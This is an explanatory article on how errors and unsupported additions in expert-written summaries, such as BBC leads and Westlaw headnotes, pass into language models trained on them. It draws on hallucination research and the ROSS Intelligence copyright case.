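# Expert-written summaries as training targets and the errors they pass on

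## What does it mean to train a model on an expert's summary?

Training on expert summaries teaches a language model (a program that generates text by predicting one word after another) to condense or classify long documents. The developer collects documents that a professional has already summarized, and adjusts the model until it produces something close to the professional's summary from the document. For example, news articles come with an introductory sentence by the journalist, and scientific papers come with an abstract. Court opinions come with headnotes, short statements of the opinion's points of law, which a publisher's editors usually write. Hospital stays end with a discharge summary, and an X-ray comes with a radiologist's diagnosis, which is in effect a summary of one or two words.

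The full document is the source, and the text the model has to produce is the target. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on source-target pairs for one task. This training rewards the model for giving a high probability to each word of the target, whether or not the source supports that word.

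Developers also use expert summaries to score models. They keep some source-summary pairs out of training, have the model summarise those sources, and compare the results with the expert's summaries. The comparison is often automatic. ROUGE, for example, is a long-established family of scores that counts the words or phrases the two summaries share. An expert's summary is called a reference summary whether it is used for training or scoring.

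The same collection of summaries can be used for both training and testing. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the single sentence its journalist wrote to introduce it. The training set has about 204,000 pairs, and the final test set has about 11,000. One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. An early model summarized it with a sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" becoming mayor. That sentence still scored 45.7 out of 100 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, because many of its other words matched the journalist's.

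### Summaries written for someone else

The main reason to train on expert summaries is that they already exist. A news site adds new article-summary pairs every day as a by-product of publishing. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, offers more than 28 million headnotes, according to a court petition by ROSS Intelligence (2025), a former competitor. Commissioning a comparable collection would mean finding qualified people and paying them to read each source in full before summarizing it.

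Nobody wrote these texts to train a model. A journalist writes an introduction to lead readers into the article, and Maynez and colleagues note that it often contains true information that the article lacks. A doctor writing a discharge summary may remember things from meeting the patient that aren't in the record. Neither writer has done anything wrong, but the model receives only the article or the record, so it has to produce words that its input doesn't support.

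Omissions can cause a similar problem. An opinion usually has several headnotes, each for a different point of law, so any one of them omits most of the opinion by design. That does no harm on Westlaw, where the reader sees the whole set above the opinion and can click from a headnote to the passage behind it. If a developer pairs a single headnote with the full opinion, the omission becomes part of the answer the model is trained to give. Westlaw's links also let a lawyer who doubts a headnote check it in seconds, but ordinary training has no such step, and the target is assumed to be right.

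### The kinds of error

Suppose a tenant falls on a shared stairway and sues the landlord. According to the court's opinion, the light had been broken for six weeks and the tenant had complained about it by letter. The court holds that the landlord may be liable, and that a jury may reduce the damages if the tenant was careless. A sound headnote on liability would read: "A landlord who has written notice of a broken light on a shared stairway, and does not repair it within thirty days, may be liable to a tenant who falls there." An editor could depart from this headnote in at least four ways.

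| Error | What the editor writes | Compared with the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported but true addition | "In the first such ruling in the state, a landlord who has written notice…" | The court does not mention that its ruling is the first. The editor knows it from other work, and it is so. |
| False statement | "A landlord who has given a tenant written notice of a broken light…" | The tenant wrote to the landlord. |
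| Omission | The sound headnote, and nothing anywhere about damages | The ruling on the tenant's carelessness has disappeared. |
| Overstatement | "A landlord is liable to a tenant who falls on an unlit shared stairway." | "May be" has become "is", and the conditions about notice and time have gone. |

The true addition is the least obvious of the four problems, since a lawyer would probably be glad of it. Whether it counts as an error depends on what it is compared with. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. "In the first such ruling in the state" is factual but unfaithful. The reverse also happens. If the judge got the date wrong and the light had been out for four weeks, a headnote that repeats "six weeks" is faithful but false.

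A hallucination is content in a summary that the source does not support, and Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, as do the headnote that reverses who notified whom and the overstated one. In the Goldsmith example, one model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article named Khan only as the likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain, such as the claim to be the first ruling in the state. It can be true or false, and a reader cannot tell which from the source alone. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source do not count as hallucinations. Omissions do not count either, because the scheme marks words in the summary and an omission leaves none to mark. A summary can therefore pass a check for hallucinations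 and still omit the most important thing in the document.

When Maynez and colleagues wrote, researchers still disagreed about whether a summary could add true information that its source lacks. They favoured accepting additions that are factual and improve the summary. That standard is sensible for a finished summary but seems weaker for training targets, as their own example suggests. The BBC journalist's introduction gave the year of the mayoral election, 2016, which is not in the article. An early GPT model fine-tuned on XSum also correctly added "2016", presumably from its earlier training, but in the same sentence it referred to a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. A model that learns to add information missing from the source will be right when it happens to have learned the fact, but its sentences will read just as smoothly when it has not.

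Errors across an archive can also be either random or systematic. Suppose that in ten thousand headnotes on landlords' liability, editors occasionally mistype the number of days, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, in cases with nothing else in common. These errors are random. Nothing in an opinion predicts them, so the correct number remains the model's best guess, and the errors tend to cancel over many examples. If editors instead drop the word "written" whenever a court requires written notice, perhaps because any practising lawyer would take it for granted, the error is systematic. It recurs with a feature of the case, so a model can learn it as a rule just as it learns the correct ones, and training on more headnotes by the same editors would reinforce it.

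Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how the publisher divides the work. One editor's odd habit produces scattered errors if opinions are assigned to editors at random, but systematic errors if that editor handles every bankruptcy case. Differences between a dataset's labels and the correct ones are called label noise. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers systematic errors, which are more troublesome.

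### One real pipeline: ROSS Intelligence

Companies seldom describe in detail how they turned an archive into training data. ROSS Intelligence is an exception because Thomson Reuters sued it. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the company to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions. The engine did not generate any text of its own. This account relies mainly on Judge Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) opinion of 29 September 2026 for the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

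Under Westlaw's guidelines, editors write each headnote to state a point of law, as distinct from the facts and the court's reasoning, and include only the facts essential to that point. They should keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible. They generally follow the court's language, but must also give enough context for a reader who does not have the opinion. These instructions are in tension, so editors have to balance them case by case.

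How much judgment this takes was disputed in the lawsuit. At the hearing transcribed in the Third Circuit's *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), ROSS's counsel argued that the system aimed to copy the opinion as closely as possible. Judge Bove replied that even in ROSS's own example of a near-verbatim headnote, the editor had taken three sentences out of a paragraph, removed the citations and decided what was salient. These choices bear on originality in copyright law, but they also matter for training, because a headnote made entirely of a court's own words can still omit or overstate something if the editor cuts a sentence that begins with "unless".

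ROSS first asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then hired a legal services company, LegalEase Solutions. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The trial judge, Bibas (2023), recorded in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the questions were supposed to be ones "that a lawyer would ask". For thousands of them, the drafters started from a headnote, which gave them an easy way to frame a question.

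The method was close to mechanical, at least according to Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), which is one party's version but reproduces pages from the drafters' guides. One guide instructs drafters to turn the headnote "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done" into a question, asking whether abandonment of property under Nevada law may be inferred from acts done. Another calculates how many memos a subject will yield, counting 293 headnotes under one topic in forgery law as 293 memos. The instructions did warn drafters against simply pasting in headnotes, according to the trial judge's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (Bibas, 2025).

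That ruling also gives some idea of how much of the editors' wording survived. Bibas compared questions, headnotes and opinions one by one, and found 2,243 headnotes for which the question very closely tracked the headnote but not the court's text. That count equals about 9% of the number of memos. It is a minimum, because the judge counted only cases too clear for a reasonable jury to dispute, within a batch that ROSS's own expert had already picked as close matches. In at least those memos, the question passed on the editor's reading of the law in nearly the editor's words.

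The drafters then graded the passages by how well they answered the question. "Great" meant completely responsive, "good" mostly responsive, "topical" somewhat responsive, and "irrelevant" not responsive. Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade. ROSS's counsel told the Third Circuit, "You need that wrong answer." A search engine has to rank passages, and it can learn to do so only if its training data includes bad matches as well as good ones.

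The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The editor had written the headnote from that passage, so when the drafter turned the headnote into a question, the passage was almost certain to answer it. The editor had already done the hard part of the task, which was finding the right paragraph in a long opinion. ROSS's training data thus took from the expert the wording of the question and, in most cases, the choice of the best answer.

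An editor's misreading could enter through the headnote or through its link to a passage. For example, the drafter might turn the overstated headnote about the stairway into "Is a landlord liable to a tenant who falls on an unlit shared stairway?" and grade the linked passage "great". The passage is about landlords who had written notice and thirty days to act, so it answers the question only in part and should have been graded "good" or "topical". Or the headnote may be sound, but the editor has linked it to the paragraph where the court sets out the tenant's argument instead of the one where it rules. The memo then presents that argument as the best available answer. And if no editor wrote a headnote on the tenant's carelessness, a drafter working through the headnotes has nothing to prompt a question about it.

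ROSS's counsel stressed that the engine returned only quotations, so that there was "no making things up". The engine did not invent wording, but it could still answer a question with a real quotation that did not settle it, and these errors would take that form. The drafters provided some protection because they could read the passage and choose another, and "most frequently" implies that they sometimes did. The record does not show how often they caught an editor's mistake, if they ever did.

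Testing would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. ROSS converted the memos into numerical data, and its counsel told Bibas that it used 80% of them for initial training and 20% for validation, which checks the trained model on examples it has not seen. Both portions came from the same drafters working from the same archive. A systematic mistake, unlike a random one, would therefore appear in both, and a model that had learned it would score better for repeating it. Thomson Reuters also trained on expert summaries, using its own headnotes for WestSearch Plus, Westlaw's AI search function.

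Errors could have travelled this way, but the case was about copyright, and nobody in it measured how many headnotes misread their opinions or how any misreadings affected the search engine. Montgomery-Reeves and the other two judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. They therefore affirmed the partial judgment for Thomson Reuters. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court* that on 2 December 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, and that ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

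## How does training copy errors from the target into the model?

The mathematics of training shows fairly clearly what a model learns from flawed targets. The usual method, maximum-likelihood training, rewards the model for giving the targets a high probability. The loss for each target is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth.

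Imagine that a great many experts summarize the same source. Let *p(y)* be the share of them who would write summary *y*, and *q(y)* the probability that the model gives to it. Since −log *q* equals −log *p* + log(*p*/*q*), the model's average loss over the experts' summaries splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the experts' distribution, which measures how unpredictable the experts are. It would be zero if they all wrote the same summary. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the experts' distribution from the model's, which is the extra loss caused by differences between the model's probabilities and theirs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every summary exactly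 the experts' probability. The best possible model therefore reproduces all the experts' habits, including the bad ones. If 5% of editors would reverse who notified whom in the stairway case, the best model also gives that mistake a probability of 5%.

A model cannot lower its loss by ignoring the occasional bad target. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that the loss has no upper limit, so a model that gave zero probability to even one expert's summary would have an infinite average loss.

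### An added year

Suppose that experts add the year of an event to 30% of their summaries of articles that do not mention the year, and that nothing in an article predicts whether they will. If the model adds a year with probability *q*, its average loss on this choice is −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.3, where it equals the entropy of the experts' choice, 0.88 bits. A model that added a year only 1% of the time would have a loss of 2.00 bits, so training would push it to add years more often, even though the articles support none of them.

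How often readers see an added year depends on how the developer generates text from the fitted model. If the model samples, choosing at random in proportion to its probabilities, 30% of its summaries will contain an added year. If it always takes the likelier option, none will. But if the experts add a year 60% of the time, a model that always takes the likelier option will add one to every summary.

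So far the experts have written nothing false, because they know the year. Unless the model learned the year in earlier training, the best it can do is guess in the proportions that experts have used for similar articles. Suppose these are 40% for 2016, 35% for 2015 and 25% for 2014, and that new articles have the same mix. A model that samples from these proportions will then give the true year with a probability of 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 35%. If it adds a year to 30% of its summaries, about 20% of all its summaries will contain a false year, even though every year in its training data was true.

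When "in" has a probability of 60%, the output also depends on whether the model chooses one word at a time or a whole summary. A model that takes the most likely word each time will write "in" and then has to name a year. But the most likely summary with a year has a probability of only 24% (0.6 × 0.4), compared with 40% for the summary without one, so a search for the most likely summary would leave the year out.

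Experiments support the idea that models fall back on such proportions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the fallback a "blind guess". They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B, an early open model, on multiple-choice questions sorted by how well the model could already answer them. For the unfamiliar questions, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one version and split equally between B and C in the other. As test questions became less familiar, each version's answers approached the proportions in its own unfamiliar training targets.

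Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same floor in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Early in training, the loss on details such as birthplace and employer levelled off at the entropy of those details across the population, which is the best a model can do without knowing anything about individuals. Once the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. A real model's guess about an unfamiliar person can therefore be worse than a guess based only on how common each detail is in the population.

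News archives contain many targets that require this kind of guess. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines in Gigaword, a collection that pairs headlines with text from the articles, and found that 35% required facts that were not in the text. One headline about Microsoft releasing a software upgrade includes the word "Thursday", but no day appears in the source text. The average loss was 34.3 on headlines that required missing facts and 20.5 on headlines that followed from the text, so much of the loss that training can still reduce comes from predicting unsupported facts. Kang and Hashimoto argue that a model can give "Thursday" a high probability only if it also invents days for other articles.

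A model could avoid giving false years by leaving years out, but maximum-likelihood training favours that only as often as the experts do it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for initial training on error-free text. Their example is birthdays, which no pattern predicts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that fits the text well should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. Real archives also contain false statements, which can only add to the model's errors.

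### Wrong labels

The same derivation applies to diagnostic labels, so the model learns how often experts give each label. The direction of the experts' errors determines whether the model's decisions are still right. Let *t* be the true probability that a case with certain features is positive, for example that an X-ray with a certain kind of shadow shows a tumour.

Suppose first that experts mislabel positive and negative cases at the same rate, *e*. A positive label can then come from a positive case that the expert got right or from a negative case that the expert got wrong. Its probability is *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*, which simplifies to

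$$(1-2e)\,t + e$$

as in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). This is above one half when (1 − 2*e*)*t* is above ½ − *e*. Since ½ − *e* is half of 1 − 2*e*, dividing both sides by 1 − 2*e* leaves *t* > ½, provided that *e* is below one half. The best yes/no decision is therefore the same as with perfect labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, the model learns a probability of 0.74 for a case whose true probability is 0.9, and 0.44 for one whose true probability is 0.4. It is less confident than it should be, but on the right side both times.

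Training can tolerate a higher share of wrong labels when there are more than two possible labels. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), the limit for *K* labels is an error rate of (*K* − 1)/*K*, if the errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. With four possible diagnoses and 70% of labels wrong, the correct diagnosis still gets 30% of the labels, while each wrong one gets only about 23%.

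Suppose experts miss 40% of true positives and make no other error. A positive label can come only from a positive case that the experts caught, so the model learns a probability of 0.6*t*, where *t* is the true probability. This is above 0.5 only when *t* is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A patient with an 80% chance of having a tumour gets a learned probability of 0.48, and a model with a cut-off of 0.5 would clear that patient. More labels from the same experts would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise. If the experts missed half or more of the positives, the model would never flag anyone.

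The positives that the experts missed may be no different from the ones they caught. Even if the errors are random in this sense, they do not cancel out, because each one marks a positive as a negative. A developer who knew the miss rate could correct the decisions by lowering the cut-off to 0.3, but developers generally cannot work out that rate from the labels alone.

### Less than ideal conditions

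These results assume unlimited data and a model that learns the probabilities exactly. With limited data, even symmetric errors do harm because they shrink the margin between the two answers. Suppose 40% of positive labels and 40% of negative labels are flipped, and cases of a certain type are truly positive 90% of the time. The ideal model learns a probability of 0.58 and still correctly predicts positive. But if the training set has only 11 such cases, there is a 29% chance that most of their labels are negative, compared with 0.03% if the labels are correct. With 101 cases, the chance is still about 5%.

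A large model can also memorize individual targets as well as the pattern they share. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions. After 50 passes over the data, it always reproduced every answer, including those it had never got right before. A mistyped deadline in one headnote could therefore survive in such a model as its answer for that opinion, even though such an error ought to cancel out over a large archive. The wrong deadline might also appear in the model's answers for other opinions. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) matches false details in a fine-tuned model's answers to particular training examples on similar topics, and hypothesizes that the details came from those examples.

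The most serious departure from the ideal is probably that experts' errors depend on the case. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute labelling errors to the difficulty of the case, the labeller's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Only the last looks much like random noise. They found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people had labelled the same pairs of sentences.

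*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives an exact condition for errors that depend on the case. The best decisions stay the same if, for every input, the most common label is still the one a correct model would rank first. Suppose radiologists miss 5% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, and the model flags an X-ray when its learned probability of a tumour exceeds 0.5. For X-rays with signs of a large tumour, the true probability needed for a flag rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. For X-rays with signs of a small tumour, the learned probability can never exceed 0.4, so the model clears all of these patients. If most tumours are large, the average miss rate will be low and give little hint of this problem.

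### Wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with the expert's label and 0 for disagreeing, a wrong label rewards the model for repeating the expert's mistake. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 0.8 and the experts miss 40% of positives, answering "yes" earns 0.48 on average and answering "no" earns 0.52. Maximum-likelihood training would teach the model these proportions, whereas a model that fully maximizes its reward would answer "no" every time. With symmetric errors, the better answer still earns more, as before, but by a smaller margin.

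Rewards can also encourage guessing even when the labels are correct. Kang and colleagues tried two schemes that gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining to answer earned −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than declining under the first scheme but worse under the second. On unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed, and those trained under the second increasingly declined. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess might earn something but "I don't know" never does. A grader that rewards a summary for matching the year an expert added, and does not penalize a wrong year, would teach a model to guess years.

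Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward, and its training labels can make those predictions wrong. When Kang and colleagues labelled all the unfamiliar training answers as correct, the resulting reward model increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were. They found that such overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

### True facts that the model did not know

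An expert's addition can cause problems even if it is true and the model memorizes it perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether learning new facts in fine-tuning makes a model worse at recalling facts it had already learned. They used short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To classify the facts, they gave PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They labeled a fact "unknown" if the correct answer never appeared and "highly known" if the most likely answer was always correct, with "maybe known" and "weakly known" in between.

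They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of these facts, and tested it on other questions. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, after training on each category alone.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, training stopped at its best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
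| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Although all the training answers were true, the model that learned only unknown facts ended up getting nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and in mixed datasets they did almost no harm if training stopped at its best point. When training continued past that point, accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of unknown facts learned. The researchers estimated that learning unknown facts equal to 10% of the dataset lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, but less, on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

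That experiment used a single model, but later work has found the same effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. It did not fall when they left out the unknown facts. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points.

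The distribution of unfamiliar facts also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught a small Qwen model the birth year, death year, university and major of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When they replaced all the birth-year questions with ones about people the model had never encountered, its accuracy on birth years it had learned earlier dropped from 54.9% to 25.2%. The same change to the death-year questions cut its accuracy on death years from 65.0% to 32.2%. Accuracy on other kinds of facts fell much less. Even a few unknown facts markedly reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. Experts who always add the same kind of detail from memory may therefore do more harm than experts who make as many additions spread across different kinds.

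Why this happens is less clear. One explanation is that the model learns a general habit of answering whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both sets were equally unknown to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. At a million facts, however, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. This suggests that new facts mostly interfere with the model's memory of similar old ones. The result is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues observed on questions that the model could never answer. A summarization model could plausibly both forget old facts and guess at unknown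 ones.

These experiments mostly used short questions without a source document. A summarizer can take most facts from its source, so only the experts' additions resemble the unknown facts in these experiments, and the effect may well be smaller. There is some evidence from more ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 examples of general instructions and responses, its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) restricted the targets to what the model already knew, which reduced false statements by two more recent models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, in tests that included writing biographies.

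## Do models trained on unsupported summaries invent more?

Summarization experiments can show whether unsupported targets do similar harm when the model has a source to work from. Many use XSum, where the target is the introductory sentence written by a BBC journalist and the source is the rest of the article.

Splitting an article this way removes information that a BBC reader would have had. A journalist uses the first sentence to say who did what, where and when, so the rest of the article need not repeat those facts. In the piece on Zac Goldsmith, the remaining text opens with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", presumably because the reader had just seen his name. His name appears later in the text, but the year of the election does not. Journalists also add colour and context from their own knowledge.

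### How often do journalists and models add things?

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models. PtGen was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, and it could copy words from the article. TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also received information about the article's topics. TranS2S and BertS2S were Transformers, the design behind today's language models. TranS2S started from random weights, while BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. The researchers left out the fine-tuned GPT model that invented "Zac Goldwin" because it had scored badly on ROUGE.

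Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The table gives the results as percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. The last column covers hallucinated summaries that all three annotators later judged to be true.

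| Writer | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

The journalists added outside material slightly more often than any of the models. This is roughly what training should produce, since a model whose targets usually contain an addition should usually make one too. But the models made intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, more than twice as often as the journalists, so copying can't fully explain these errors. Some of the journalists' intrinsic hallucinations (7.4%) may not be mistakes. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the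 presidency without connecting them.

The models' additions were also much less reliable. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. They confirmed only about 6% of those with an extrinsic hallucination, which is the basis for the paper's finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. (For BertS2S, the most accurate of the four, the figure was just under 90%.)

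That finding probably exaggerates how often the added details were wrong, because the annotators judged each summary as a whole. A summary failed if it had one false detail or if the annotators disagreed. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked each name, place, date and number separately in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a later pretrained model. Of the 862 that came from outside the article, 441 (51%) were true. BART correctly placed a park in Cardiff when the article gave only the park's name, but it gave the wrong name for the café in the Sydney siege. BART is a better summarizer than the four earlier models, but the method of counting also matters, because a sentence with one true addition and one false one is counted as wrong when researchers judge whole sentences and as half right when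 they check each detail.

Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and did not check them. That seems reasonable for BBC news, and more recent work gives it some indirect support. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human reference summaries are factually more reliable than those of large language models, and the gap widens when checkers consult outside knowledge. But the journalists' summaries could still contain mistakes, and some of the models' false statements may have come from imitating them, though these data can't show how many.

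A more basic limitation is that all four models were trained on the same sentences, with no model trained on clean targets for comparison. The targets may have taught the models to add things, or summarizing a news article in one sentence without adding anything may just be difficult.

### Changing the training summaries

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the training targets by varying them. They classed a training pair as potentially noisy if the summary contained a named entity (such as a person, place, date or number) that did not appear in the article. About 150,000 pairs were potentially noisy and 50,000 were clean. Three quarters of the pairs were therefore potentially noisy, which is close to the 73% of journalists' summaries in which the annotators had found extrinsic hallucinations.

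They then trained BART on sets of 50,000 pairs that ranged from entirely clean to entirely noisy, and tested every version on the same articles. As the share of noisy pairs rose, a smaller proportion of the entities in BART's summaries were factual. PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer, showed the same trend. With only clean pairs, 91.8% of BART's entities were factual, compared with 82.8% for BART trained on the full XSum training set. This comparison is less controlled than the main experiment because the full set is also four times as large, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect.

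ROUGE, by contrast, rose with the amount of noise, because it measures overlap with the journalist's sentence whether or not the article supports that sentence. A developer who used ROUGE to choose among these training sets would therefore have picked one of the noisier ones.

Caution is warranted because a classifier, not a person, judged which entities were factual, and it caught only 56% of the false additions in a test on hand-labelled examples. It also relied partly on a model trained on XSum, so it could share some of the tendencies it was supposed to detect. Still, it could somewhat distinguish good additions from bad ones. Among entities that BART added after training on noisy pairs, 50.5% of those the classifier accepted also appeared in the journalist's summary, compared with 12.7% of those it rejected.

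The other problem is that the clean and noisy pairs came from different articles. Journalists may add more to some kinds of story than to others, so the mixture may have changed the subject matter as well as the targets. I suspect this explains only a small part of the result, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, avoided this problem by changing the summaries but not the sources. They used Autochart, a handcrafted set of chart descriptions that contain only what the charts support, and made a second version by inserting unsupported sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, at random places. They then fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model, on each version and read 50 outputs from each. They found no hallucinations after training on the original descriptions and 27 extrinsic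 ones after training on the altered ones.

Only the targets differed, so this is good evidence that unsupported targets cause unsupported output. However, GPT-2's sentences were cruder than anything an expert would add, and they also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive.

The same researchers also examined human-written summaries of charts on Statista, a statistics website. In a sample of 50, 20 contained information that was not in the chart. After training on this collection, T5 included such information in 18 of 50 outputs. These samples are too small to establish either rate precisely (20 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%), but the similarity fits the prediction that a model adds unsupported information about as often as the people who wrote its training summaries.

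The researchers then used a second model to remove sentences that did not seem to follow from the chart, and trained T5 again. Only 4 of 50 outputs now contained hallucinations, even though the filter had made mistakes on 31 of 100 sampled summaries. In a separate evaluation by 25 readers, the share of outputs judged to contain outside information fell from 38% to 17%. The model thus hallucinated more when unsupported sentences were added to its targets and less when they were removed.

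### What the model contributes

Invented details can come from a model's earlier training as well as from its targets. Associations learned from general text before fine-tuning can override the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* by swapping names in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. One paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France. The researchers changed only his name, to Naoki Tsukahara. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, then wrote that the athlete "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

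BART made this error much more often with some names than with others. It replaced the stated nationality with the one the name suggested in 27.1% of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African, and 2.8% when it came from the Americas.

To find out where the associations came from, Ladhak and colleagues tested BART before fine-tuning by having it predict people's citizenship from their names alone. The nationalities it predicted most accurately were generally the ones the fine-tuned model wrongly inserted most often, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Pretraining therefore seems to influence which nationality the model invents.

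How often BART invents a nationality depends heavily on the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on articles and summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, or from the *New York Times*, instead of XSum made the errors rarer but left the pattern across nationalities much the same. Keeping XSum but training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, again with little change in the pattern.

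Cleaner targets probably explain only part of the improvement with the other news collections, because their summaries also copy more from the articles, which leaves fewer opportunities to invent anything. Copying can make a large difference even when the targets are the same. PEGASUS, also fine-tuned on XSum, copied about eight words in a row on average, compared with BART's two, and made the nationality error for only 4.6% of Asian names.

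Models can also learn the content they add from their training summaries. Cao and colleagues compared two models that filled in missing entities, one trained on XSum and the other on the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection. For many of BART's true additions, only the XSum model gave the right entity a high probability. When it gave the entity a much higher probability than the other model did, the entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar from the other collection. BART had apparently learned many of these facts from other BBC stories in XSum. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) likewise traces some of a summarizer's stock phrases to fine-tuning and finds them very common in XSum's training summaries.

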